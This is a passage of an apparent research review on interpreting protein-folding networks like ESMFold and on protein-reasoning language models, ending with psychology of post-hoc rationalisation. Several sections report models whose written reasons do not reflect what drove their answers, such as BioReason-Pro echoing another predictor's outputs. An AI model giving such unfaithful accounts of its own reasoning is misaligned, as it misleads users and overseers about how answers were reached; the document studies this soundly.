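The main experiment uses activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. Lu and colleagues first run ESMFold on a donor protein that contains a hairpin and save the vectors for that region. Then they run it on a target protein with two helices joined by a turn and replace the vectors for that region with the donor's, lining up the two turns. The target's sequence does not change, so if the output now has a hairpin in place of the helices, the copied vectors were enough to produce it.

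The team used 95 helical proteins as targets and drew donors from about 80,000 hairpins. When they overwrote both records in every block, about 40% of roughly 5,000 trials produced a hairpin. The criterion for a hairpin was fairly lenient, since each strand needed only two residues.

Patching inside ESM-2 or the coordinate module rarely worked. Even replacing the target's amino acids with the donor's produced fewer hairpins than patching the trunk. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the trunk's vectors carry information that the raw sequence lacks. Another explanation is that patching has a stronger effect because it restores the donor's vectors in every block, whereas after a sequence change the rest of the protein can influence the region throughout the calculation.

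To find out when each record matters, the researchers repeated the roughly 2,000 successful trials, overwriting one record in one block each time. Patching the residue record worked in about 40% of these trials at the first block and stopped working after the first eight blocks. Patching the pair record began to work around block 25 and succeeded in about 20% of trials by block 35. As shares of all the original trials, these rates would be about 16% and 8%, so changing one record once is usually not enough. Patching helices into hairpins worked in the same two ranges of blocks, with higher success rates of about 70% and 33%.

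The early window closes because by then the trunk has copied the relevant information into the pair record. After a residue patch at the first block, the pair record shifted towards the donor's values almost entirely within the next ten blocks. When Lu and colleagues stopped the copying during those blocks, the shift never happened, even after copying resumed. This also prevented most of the hairpins, while stopping the copying later made little difference. A patch to the pair record at the first block did not last because later updates soon moved the values back towards the target's.

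### Steering the charges

These experiments show where the information goes, but not what it is about. Lu and colleagues tested charge, because attraction between opposite charges on the two strands stabilizes many real hairpins. They looked for a direction in the residue record that separates positive from negative residues:

v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖.

The vector s̄₊ is the mean of the average vectors for lysine, arginine and histidine, the three positively charged amino acids. Likewise, s̄₋ is the mean of the average vectors for aspartate and glutamate, the two negatively charged ones. The averages come from 200 helical proteins, so that v does not also reflect the distances typical of hairpins.

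Adding a multiple of v to a residue's vector should make the model treat the residue as more positive, and subtracting it should do the opposite. This is called steering. In about 500 helical regions, the researchers added αv to the vector of every residue on one arm and subtracted it on the other, over 15 consecutive blocks. They set α to three standard deviations of the residues' normal values along v.

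Steering often changed the structure only partly, so the researchers measured how many facing pairs of residues formed the hydrogen bonds that hold two strands together, rather than counting complete hairpins. These bonds appeared mainly when steering began in the first few blocks, which is also when the residue record is copied. The researchers excluded proteins that had shrunk to less than 70% of their original size (measured by radius of gyration), because a general collapse would also bring the two arms together.

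As a control, they gave both arms of 500 existing hairpins the same charge. The strands moved apart by at most about 10 Å, and the effect was again strongest in the early blocks. It made no difference whether both arms became positive or both negative. Opposite charges brought the arms of helical regions closer together, whichever arm was positive.

This is good evidence that the relation between the two arms along v affects the prediction. But v may encode side-chain length as well as charge, because lysine and arginine have longer side chains than aspartate and glutamate. The control doesn't rule this out, because long side chains opposite short ones would also form a mixed pattern. The control also steered hairpins, while the main experiment steered helices, and many kinds of disturbance might push a hairpin's strands apart. Steering the same hairpins by the same amount in random directions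 would show how much of the 10 Å is due to charge.

Even if v represents charge, ESMFold may have learned only that opposite charges often face each other in hairpins, without calculating any electrical force.

### From chemistry to distances

By the later blocks, the pair record contains a map of the structure. Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe,

predicted distance between i and j = w · z_ij + b,

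on 400 proteins and tested it on 200 others. In the late blocks its R², the share of the variation in distance that it accounts for, was about 0.9. The figure depends on the proteins. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.67 with a similar probe on a different set of 500.

A probe shows only that z_ij contains the distances, so the researchers also changed them. They moved z_ij along the probe's direction w to bring facing residues to 5.5 Å apart, a typical spacing for paired strands. When they did this in blocks 20 to 35, up to about 40% of the facing pairs formed hydrogen bonds, but the push was very large, at 20 standard deviations compared with three for charge.

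A simpler experiment shows how the coordinate module uses the map. Multiplying the whole pair record by a number above one just before it enters the module makes the predicted protein expand, and using a number below one makes it contract. Multiplying the residue record the same way has almost no effect on the protein's size.

The pair record also changes how residues exchange information, but this matters less for the hairpin. After a pair patch at block 27, exchange between residues that touch only in the donor increased by up to 400%. Yet when Lu and colleagues switched off the pair record's influence on this exchange, the number of hairpins fell by only 10–20%. Most of its effect on the shape must therefore occur in another way, probably directly through the coordinate module.

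All these interventions put ESMFold into unusual states. The altered structures have low confidence scores, and some have overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain. Inverse folding, which proposes a sequence for a given shape, produced no sequences that folded into the altered structures. A network may respond to charge in such a state but rely on something else when it processes an ordinary protein.

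Hairpins are also short, at 12 to 25 residues, and contacts between distant parts of a chain may depend on other mechanisms. Lu and colleagues studied only ESMFold, and they caution that the two stages may not apply to AlphaFold2, which starts from an alignment instead of ESM-2's output.

### Giving names to features

Lu and colleagues had to decide in advance to look for charge and distance. Sparse autoencoders can suggest properties that nobody thought to test. They are useful because single numbers in a network rarely have one meaning. A network can store more concepts than it has numbers in a vector by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector x as

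x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n,

where each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary and each f says how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few features describe any one residue. An analyst can then look at what the residues that activate a feature have in common.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied this to the smallest version of ESM-2. In some layers, more than 2,500 features matched a known biological concept, such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 of the network's neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, but none matched the other concepts. They also had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features and use its descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, though Claude could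 also see the proteins' database entries.

InterPLM includes one causal test. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and some features respond to this pattern. When Simon and Zou increased these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. The effect is on predicted amino acids, not on a predicted shape.

InterProt, by Adams and colleagues (2025), also analyzes ESM-2, and adds a viewer and human ratings of how interpretable the features are. Feature dictionaries for sequence models have since become much larger. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses one with 16,384 features, computed for 6.8 billion proteins. But a feature that matches a structural concept may play no part in predicting the structure. The review *From conservation scores to language models* makes the same point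 about attention weights, which set how much information the model passes between residues. In one analysis, up to 63% of the strongest weights connected residues that are close in space, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on structure.

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to the prediction itself by training autoencoders on the version of ESM-2 that feeds ESMFold. When they steered features in that model, ESMFold predicted a structure with more of its surface exposed to water, even though the sequence was unchanged. They did not examine the calculation inside ESMFold's trunk.

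### Autoencoders on the trunk

Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residue and pair records of ESMFold's trunk, at five blocks from the first to the last. Each residue activates at most 16 of 8,192 features, and each pair at most 16 of 4,096.

A language model then names each feature. For a residue feature, it receives the ten or so residues that activate the feature most, along with each residue's amino acid type, local structure, exposure to water, number of contacts and any database annotation. It returns a label of two to five words, a category, and a judgement on whether the feature merely detects one type of amino acid. For a pair feature, it receives statistics on distance and separation in the sequence, along with a few examples, such as a leucine and a tryptophan that are 51 positions apart in the chain but 4.8 Å from each other, both in strands. The language model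 named 8,567 features in total.

The feature labels fit the evidence reasonably well. Features labelled as amino-acid detectors did mostly respond to one amino acid. Liu and colleagues treat this as an independent check because they withheld the exact percentages from the language model. But every example it received included the amino acid, so it could estimate the percentages. In a more useful check, the researchers grouped pair features by label and used each group to predict strand pairing and helix contacts. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random true case ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Features with strand labels scored 0.938 for strand pairing and 0.839 for helix contacts. Features with helix labels scored 0.737 for strand pairing and 0.989 for helix contacts.

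Labels can still mislead when a concept is closely tied to one amino acid. A residue feature that seemed to detect sites where sugars attach scored 0.950, but these sites require asparagine, and among asparagines alone the feature scored only 0.563.

To measure what the trunk adds, the researchers trained one probe on ESM-2's last layer and another on the same layer plus the trunk's features. In the table, a ladder is a run of paired residues along two neighbouring strands, and orientation is whether the strands run in the same or opposite directions.

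| Property | ESM-2 only | With trunk features | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| A ladder continues | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Orientation of two strands | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Residue binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Shuffled trunk features changed the scores by no more than 0.010. The trunk therefore adds a lot of information about relations between residues and almost none about single residues, which fits Lu and colleagues' account of the pair record. Zhang and colleagues recovered contacts from ESM-2 quite accurately by another method, so the gain for contacts does not mean that ESM-2 contains little information about them. The trunk may mainly turn information already in ESM-2 into a form that a simple probe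 can read.

On a set of proteins linked to brain diseases, Liu and colleagues' features located active sites with an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.650 for InterPLM's. Most of this advantage probably comes from ESMFold's larger sequence model, since the trunk adds so little about active sites. A measure of how little each residue had changed during evolution did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.927.

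### Testing the links between features

Liu and colleagues also wanted to know how earlier features contribute to later ones. For a feature i in one block and a feature j in a later one, they computed

E_ij = f_i ∫₀¹ ∂f_j(αf) / ∂f_i dα.

This means adding up how sensitive j is to i as all the earlier features are scaled together from zero to their actual values (α goes from 0 to 1). A large E_ij suggests that i contributes to j.

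They tested the suggested links between features i and j by removing i during a prediction and measuring the change in j. As a control, they made a different change to the same vectors, equal in size and in alignment with the direction that j responds to. In the residue record, removing the linked feature had 1.42 times the effect of the control, and a larger effect in 62% of cases. In the pair record, the ratio was 1.64 and the effect was larger in 88% of cases. Many of the links in the pair record are therefore probably real, while those in the residue record are less certain. Removing any single feature had little effect on the predicted fold, so no single named feature explains it.

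The researchers then checked the links against biochemistry, using rules that match keywords in the labels. The rules supported about 73% of the links. One supported link runs from a leucine feature to a long-range contact, which makes sense because leucine tends to be buried, where distant parts of the chain meet. One rejected link runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to bonds between cysteines, which neither amino acid can form.

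The 73% is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not say how often the rules would support randomly paired features. Some rules are very permissive. For instance, a residue feature in the "contact" category counts as related to all four specific kinds of geometry. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some links failed only because the rules don't cover them. More fundamentally, biochemistry can't show whether a link accurately describes how the model works. ESMFold might use glycine and histidine to predict a cysteine bond, perhaps because they often occur nearby. The link would then describe the model correctly but explain the protein poorly.

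### What one can say about a hairpin

For a hairpin whose arms carry opposite charges, the two studies support at most an explanation like this:

ESMFold's early blocks copied information about the two arms into the pair record, including their opposite charges, which favoured pairing. Later blocks represented the facing residues as close together, and the coordinate module placed them accordingly.

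The table shows the evidence for each part.

| Words in the explanation | Supported by intervention | Supported by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "copied information about the two arms" | Blocking the copying prevented most patched hairpins | Probes can identify the amino acids from the pair record by about block 15 |
| "including their charges" | Not tested separately | Probes can read charge from the pair record |
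| "opposite charges favoured pairing" | Steering the arms towards opposite charges produced strand-like bonds | Positive and negative residues separate along v |
| "represented the facing residues as close together" | Steering the distances produced strand-like bonds | Probes predict distances with R² near 0.9 |
| "placed them accordingly" | Scaling the pair record scaled the whole structure | Not needed |

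The evidence in the second row is weaker than it looks, because Lu and colleagues steered charge in the residue record and blocked the copying in separate experiments. To show that charge acts through the pair record, they would have to do both at once. Neither study traced a named feature through to a particular hairpin, so adding that features named "strand pairing" were active would give only a correlation.

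"Favoured" is also a weaker claim than "caused". The interventions show that charge can push ESMFold towards a hairpin, mostly in proteins where it would otherwise predict helices. In the invented protein from the start of this report, the model predicted a hairpin because of four familiar residues at the start of the stretch. Steering the charges in that protein might well strengthen or weaken the hairpin, even though charge played no part in the original prediction. To say that ESMFold predicted a particular hairpin because of its charges, an analyst would have to erase the charge information from that protein's own vectors, without adding any of the opposite sign, and see whether the hairpin disappears. The analyst should also repeat this test for other properties, such as how oily the side chains are, since the explanation mentions charge rather than oiliness only because Lu and colleagues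 chose to steer charge.

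## Language models that fold proteins and answer questions about them

Unlike ESMFold, several newer systems answer questions about proteins in ordinary language, and two also predict the structure. Most of their answers concern structure, such as how far apart two residues are, or function, such as which reaction an enzyme speeds up. Some also explain why a protein has its function, but none of the studies below tests explanations of why a protein has its structure.

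### A chat model that learned to fold

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, taught the general-purpose chat model Qwen3-8B to predict protein structures. They left its original weights unchanged and trained about 700 million additional ones. ESM-C, a protein language model, first turns each residue into a vector, which takes the place of a word in Qwen's input. Qwen then processes the protein twice, and the second pass uses the result of the first. A single linear layer then converts each residue's final vector into nine numbers that give the residue's position and orientation.

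The model answers the question in a third pass, during which it can use what the second pass stored for every residue at each of Qwen's 36 layers. Lu, Bau and Jin call this stored information the memory of the protein. QUEEN's language model uses Leela's activations in a similar way, but here the same language model both folds the protein and answers the question.

RumiFold predicts protein structures reasonably well, but it isn't among the best predictors. On 334 test proteins, its average TM-score was 0.840, compared with 0.832 for SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model of similar trained size, and 0.871 for ESMFold. On a harder set of proteins with no close relatives in RumiFold's training data, RumiFold scored 0.522 and SimpleFold scored 0.575.

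The researchers also trained RumiFold to answer questions about distances, contacts and how deeply residues are buried. They took the correct answers from the structure it had predicted, not from the experimental one. This rewards the model for describing its own prediction accurately, even when the prediction is wrong. An early analysis showed that some answers came straight from ESM-C's vectors, so the researchers added noise to the input in a quarter of the questions. To answer these correctly, the model had to describe the degraded fold it had produced.

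After training, the distances in RumiFold's answers differed from those in its predicted structure by 2.6 Å on average. The researchers then switched off seven of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between positions, while it processed the question. The average error rose to 6.6 Å, although the model could still identify the residue at a given position. Its answers about distance therefore depend on its internal representation of the fold.

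The chess and Go models had no comparable training reward for agreement between their words and their own results. But RumiFold's words describe the shape it predicted, not what led to that shape, and none of its question types are about why the chain folds as it does.

### What its answers about function depend on

Biologists describe what proteins do with a standard vocabulary, the Gene Ontology (GO). RumiFold predicted GO terms for 3,726 test proteins and scored 0.683 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The same language model without folding training scored 0.638, so learning to fold helped. GO-GPT, a specialised predictor, scored 0.666. But on proteins less than 50% identical to any training protein, GO-GPT and RumiFold scored about the same, at 0.511 and 0.508.

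Lu, Bau and Jin used a form of activation patching to find out what these answers depend on. They took 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold labelled catalytic and replaced the catalytic residues, which carry out the reaction, and two neighbours on each side with alanine, a small amino acid. RumiFold stopped labelling 32% of the enzymes catalytic, compared with 3% when the researchers replaced other residues. They then restored the original memory at the catalytic residues while keeping the altered sequence. This brought back 90% of the lost answers, while restoring the memory elsewhere brought back 3%.

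This is good evidence that what RumiFold stores about those residues can decide its answer. For the other two thirds of the enzymes, the rest of the protein was enough. Steering was less precise. Adding a direction for RNA binding made RumiFold report this function for 76% of the proteins that lacked it, but steering towards a function also removed many of the other terms it had written before.

One example comes close to an explanation that is both true and faithful. In 2023, experimenters showed that the human protein TMEM68 makes a type of fat and loses this ability when a single histidine, His130, is mutated. TMEM68 itself was not in RumiFold's training data. When RumiFold named the protein's function, His130 received more attention than any other residue, and erasing His130 from the memory lowered the probability of "catalytic" from 0.85 to 0.65. So RumiFold called TMEM68 an enzyme partly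 because of His130, which the protein needs to make the fat.

However, the researchers, not RumiFold, worked this out, and they chose the example. Across 369 enzymes, attention identified known active sites only about as well as a measure of how buried each residue is.

### The evidence that RumiFold cites

RumiFold can also write such reasons itself. Lu, Bau and Jin trained it to list the functional residues, draw an inference from them and name the function. In one answer, it correctly lists the residues that bind a zinc ion and concludes that the protein is a zinc-dependent protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins. In another, it correctly identifies a catalytic aspartate but calls the protein a serine protease, a type that uses a serine instead. Of 113 such answers, 57 had both the residues and the function right, 38 had only one right, and 18 had neither right.

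When the researchers erased the memory of the residues that a statement cited, RumiFold still generated the statement 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that the statement has no basis in the protein, because the memory of other residues may contain the same information. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers put RumiFold's own statements about residues in the prompt and had it predict functions. Its score fell from 0.682 to 0.624, and it fell just as far when the positions in the statements were random or when the statements came from another protein. The content of the cited evidence therefore made no measurable difference to RumiFold's predictions.

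So RumiFold's answers can depend on functional residues, and it can write about them, but its text does not describe this dependence. The researchers warn against treating these texts as evidence of how the model computes its answers.

### Could reasoning in words change a structure?

RumiFold folds the protein before it reads the question, so nothing it writes can affect the structure. In *Technical Report I*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Calpha, a model they hope will eventually use reasoning to shape its predictions. Calpha is based on a newer chat model, Qwen3.5-9B. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen outputs a special token that starts SimpleFold. SimpleFold receives information about the protein only through Qwen's vectors for the residues.

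Calpha's average TM-scores on three test sets were 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900. A version of SimpleFold that received ESM-2's vectors directly scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. The two systems also differed in their training, but there is no sign that going through the chat model improved the structures. Protein training lowered Qwen's accuracy on 350 general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. RumiFold lost 14 to 21 percentage points on four general benchmarks. When someone asked one version what it had been trained on, with insulin as its input protein, it answered that it had trained as a nurse.

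Liu, Shi and colleagues want a scientist to be able to tell Calpha about a mechanism and get a better structure. They have not yet measured whether an instruction or a line of reasoning changes the coordinates, and leave this to future work. The result would matter for explanation too, because if reasons written beforehand affected the structure, a researcher could alter one and see whether the structure changed.

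General chat models can't yet be tested in this way without a folding tool, because they can barely predict structures. Liu, Shi and colleagues asked four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to write coordinates for 180 proteins. The models' average TM-scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, while random chains scored about 0.14. Such a model might still give a good textbook explanation of a fold, but it would have no useful prediction of its own to explain.

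In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning about protein structures improves general reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the geometry of 1,000 proteins and on 12,000 questions about it, such as whether two residues touch. Its average accuracy on ten benchmarks that don't involve proteins rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Training on answers from random arrangements of points raised accuracy by only 0.92 percentage points, and training on shuffled answers did not raise it. The effect may not be general, since training on the questions alone did not help a model from another family, Gemma.

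A program computed all 12,000 answers from known coordinates. Protein structures can supply a very large number of such questions at almost no cost, but the answers describe where the residues are without explaining why they are there.

### Models that write out their steps

Most biological reasoning models read a protein or DNA sequence as plain text, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) instead connects a language model to a network trained on DNA. It writes out steps from a mutation to a disease, and its main test was whether it named the right disease.

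A 2026 successor, described in *BioReason-Pro* by Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues, predicts protein function. The researchers knew of no large collection of human-written reasoning to train it on, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 write examples for more than 130,000 proteins. Arc Institute, the research institute behind the model, says in its post *BioReason-Pro* that GPT-5 received each protein's existing GO terms, if there were any, along with other information about the protein. GPT-5 was therefore often writing reasons for an answer it already had. Reinforcement learning then rewarded BioReason-Pro for correct GO terms, regardless of its reasoning.

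A language model judge gave BioReason-Pro's summaries of protein function an average of 8 out of 10. When the developers asked 27 colleagues to compare its predictions with entries in UniProt, a large protein database, the colleagues preferred the predictions 79% of the time. Neither result shows that the model's written steps led to its answer, although Arc Institute promises users an explanation of "how it reached that conclusion".

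*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) tested what these answers depend on. BioReason-Pro receives vectors computed from the protein's sequence and text that includes GO-GPT's predictions. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, BioReason-Pro's score on 14,102 human proteins hardly changed, from 0.855 to 0.856. When they combined inputs from two proteins, its answer agreed with GO-GPT's predictions in 99.7% of cases. Lu, Bau and Jin found that BioReason-Pro scored 0.655 when given predictions that scored 0.662 on their own. The most faithful explanation for many of its answers would therefore be that they follow GO-GPT's predictions.

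The written steps can also contradict the answer. In 53 of the mixed cases, the text included information about the protein's family that pointed to a function missing from GO-GPT's predictions. In 23 of these, BioReason-Pro described that function in its own words but left it out of the final answer. For example, one response mentions a part of the protein that recognises DNA but lists no DNA-binding term.

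BioReason's steps begin by stating which DNA base has changed. The original weights were not public, so Fang and colleagues used a retrained version. Its most accurate form stated the same change, from T to C, in all 145 test responses, and was right about only 7.2% of the substitutions. The researchers then trained BioReason to name the changed bases. Accuracy rose to 67.1% but fell to 12.2% when they shuffled the DNA, so these statements now depended on the DNA. (On genomes that were not in the training data, accuracy was only 14.8%.) Yet shuffling lowered the accuracy of the disease predictions by just 2.1 percentage points, so BioReason had learned to state the evidence more accurately without relying on it much for its answer.

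Some models do use the sequence. When a protein's name conflicted with its sequence, Prot2Text-V2, which writes descriptions of protein function, followed the sequence in 97.0% of cases. However, it has no step that gives reasons, and reinforcement learning on written reasoning may not be a good way to add one. *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding* (Fan, Ma and colleagues) found that such training mainly reinforced superficial keyword patterns, and argues that models should call external tools instead.

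### What could judge an explanation

The table shows what four of these models output and what the main evaluations measured.

| Model | Structure | Function | Written reasons | What the evaluations measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumiFold | Coordinates, distances, contacts | GO terms, descriptions | Functional residues | Coordinates, terms, wording, cited residues |
| Calpha | Coordinates | Not tested | Not tested | Coordinates |
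| Prot2Text-V2 | None | Descriptions | None | Similarity to database entries |
| BioReason-Pro | None | GO terms, summaries | Steps towards a function | Terms, summaries, expert preference |

In chess, Stockfish can check within seconds whether a threat works. A program can check a statement about the distance between two residues just as quickly, but testing a claim that their attraction holds the protein together takes a laboratory experiment or a very reliable physical model. Researchers also trained chess commentators on hundreds of thousands of forum comments, and there is no comparable collection for proteins. UniProt has many descriptions of what proteins do, but few that explain what each residue contributes to the shape. *BioVERSE* (2025), which describes another system of this kind, says the field still needs standard tests of interpretability and factual grounding.

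Benchmarks for descriptions of protein function usually measure how closely the text matches a database entry. On one such measure, which counts shared phrases, RumiFold scored 41.0 and Prot2Text-V2 scored 39.0. Copying the description of the most similar training protein, as measured by ESM-2's vectors, scored higher, at 42.9. A description can also match the entry closely but contain an important biological error. One of RumiFold's descriptions closely matches the database entry for a transport protein but names the wrong sugar.

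Developers could use another model as an inexpensive way to check explanations. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) cites rbio1, whose developers trained it with biological models as "soft verifiers". Current structure predictors would be poor at checking explanations of folding. AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same fold after damaging changes to the sequence, so checking against its predictions would lead developers to reject many true claims that a residue is essential.

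A mutation scan would be a better source of scores. Experimenters replace residues one at a time, or in pairs, and measure how much stability the protein loses. Let D_i be the loss from replacing residue i, and D_ij the loss from replacing both i and j. To test whether two residues stabilise the protein through their attraction to each other, one can compute

C_ij = D_ij − D_i − D_j.

If the attraction contributes one unit of stability and the residues do nothing else, replacing either residue or both removes one unit. C_ij is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each residue contributes independently, C_ij is 0. In the invented hairpin from the start of this report, replacing the charged residues would not reduce stability, so the explanation based on charge would score badly. Replacing the oily side chains would reduce stability a lot.

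UniProt already records the effects of some mutations, though often on activity rather than stability. Lu, Bau and Jin tested RumiFold on 699 replacements recorded as reducing or abolishing activity and 475 recorded as harmless. RumiFold's answer changed for 12% of the first group and 7% of the second. It is therefore no substitute for the experiment, but a trainer could use UniProt's records to score claims about which residues matter.

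Even if replacing a lysine measurably destabilizes the protein, the lost charge may not be the only reason, because the replacement also removes the lysine's long side chain. Swapping the two charged residues would be a more specific test, since it should largely preserve the attraction between them. Scores from such experiments would reward explanations that are true of the protein. To also reward explanations that are faithful to how the model reached its answer, a trainer would have to intervene on the model's memory of the cited residues.

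## Explanations composed after the fact

GPT-5 wrote the texts from which BioReason-Pro learned to reason, often after being given the protein's function. Such a text can be sound biology, but it can't be a record of how anyone worked out the function. People also compose reasons after the fact, and psychologists have studied this for about fifty years. Their experiments, along with newer ones on language models, suggest how to test whether a Go model's written reasons have anything to do with how it chose its move.

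### Rationalisation, error and lying

A post-hoc rationalisation is a justification that a person or model composes after reaching an answer, and that does not report how they reached it. Suppose a Go model plays on the left side and writes that the move rescues three of its stones there. The explanation is faithful if the model chose the move because it judged those stones to be in danger, even if that judgement was wrong. If it instead chose the move because the opponent had just played nearby, and considered the three stones only when writing the explanation, the explanation is a rationalisation, whether or not the stones needed rescuing.

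A model can rationalise without lying. To lie, it would have to know the real reason and give a different one in order to mislead, and a written explanation doesn't show whether it has done that.

An explanation composed after the fact can also be honest and correct. A player who has forgotten why she made a move might look through the game record, notice that she answered every nearby move that evening, and conclude that she did the same here. Or she might guess. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely tell a story that their evidence doesn't support. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define it by the missing evidence rather than by falsehood, because such a story can be true by accident. If the player guesses correctly why she made the move, her explanation is also faithful only by accident, and it gives no reason to trust her next guess.

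### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

The classic evidence in humans comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it. In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer (here Tide), from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers in other ways, such as by saying that their mother used Tide.

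Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider should answer equally well. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague gave people a job applicant's file and varied five facts in it, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers judged the applicant and reported how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers who never saw the file estimated the same effects from a one-line description of each fact. The table shows the correlations.

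| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the observers (0.98) were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The same standard would be useful for Go models. A model's explanation of its own move should predict the first model's behaviour better than an explanation by a second model that sees only the board and the move.

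These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have decided between pairs that people liked for other reasons. Critics have also disputed the statistics of the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found signs of self-knowledge in it. Bortolotti adds that a shopper may hear "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice rather than explain what caused it. Go commentators face the same ambiguity when asked "Why this move?"

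*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair without knowing what made that pair feel better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an explanation that is supposed to report what caused the answer, because the shopper's account still leaves out the effect of position.

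### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual explanations of this kind. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% even counting every later sign of suspicion. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

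Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that people had not noticed the swaps. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice and keep quiet. They repeated the experiment on a computer, measured people's pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped trials. With colour photographs, people identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. With faces, they identified only 29%, though their pupils widened at swapped faces whether or not they reported the swap. Some said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and gave reasons for the wrong picture anyway.

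People may also still remember their original choice. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) showed 88 people altered versions of their own ratings of faces. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials.

The swaps are therefore weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they first seemed, because a person who knows that the picture is wrong and plays along isn't confabulating. But whether people noticed the swap hardly matters for judging explanations, because the reasons they gave could not have caused the choice, and nothing in their tone or detail showed this.

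People can also be quite good at explaining their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard. But every attribute was on the screen, and people were deliberately weighing them. The cues that a Go network picks up in training may be more like the position of a pair of stockings, which no one thought they were weighing.

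### Why training invites rationalisation

Training for the chess and Go models described so far scores the answer, and sometimes the explanation, but not whether one led to the other. The argument that ordinary training leads to rationalisation begins with this premise.

The next premise is that many texts fit the same answer. A good Go move usually does several things at once, and a commentator could mention any of them. A model can also arrive at the same text and move in two ways. If x is the position, t the text and m the move, then

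P(t, m | x) = P(t | x) · P(m | t, x) = P(m | x) · P(t | m, x).

The middle expression describes a model that writes its text first and lets the text influence the move, while the one on the right describes a model that chooses the move first and then writes text to fit it. Both can produce the same pairs of text and move equally often, in which case any score computed from only the text and the move will have the same average for both.

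This shows only that training permits rationalisation. To conclude that training produces it, we also need the premise that text which readers or judges accept tends to differ from text that gives the real cause. In Go, the two probably differ in some positions. Players accept reasons about groups, territory and influence. "The opponent's last stone was nearby" would sound like a poor reason even when it is the real one, and some of a network's cues may have no name. Where the network relies on things players already talk about, rewarding acceptable text does little harm. The risk of rationalisation is greatest for moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which people most want explained.

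### Writing first, sharing weights, needing the text

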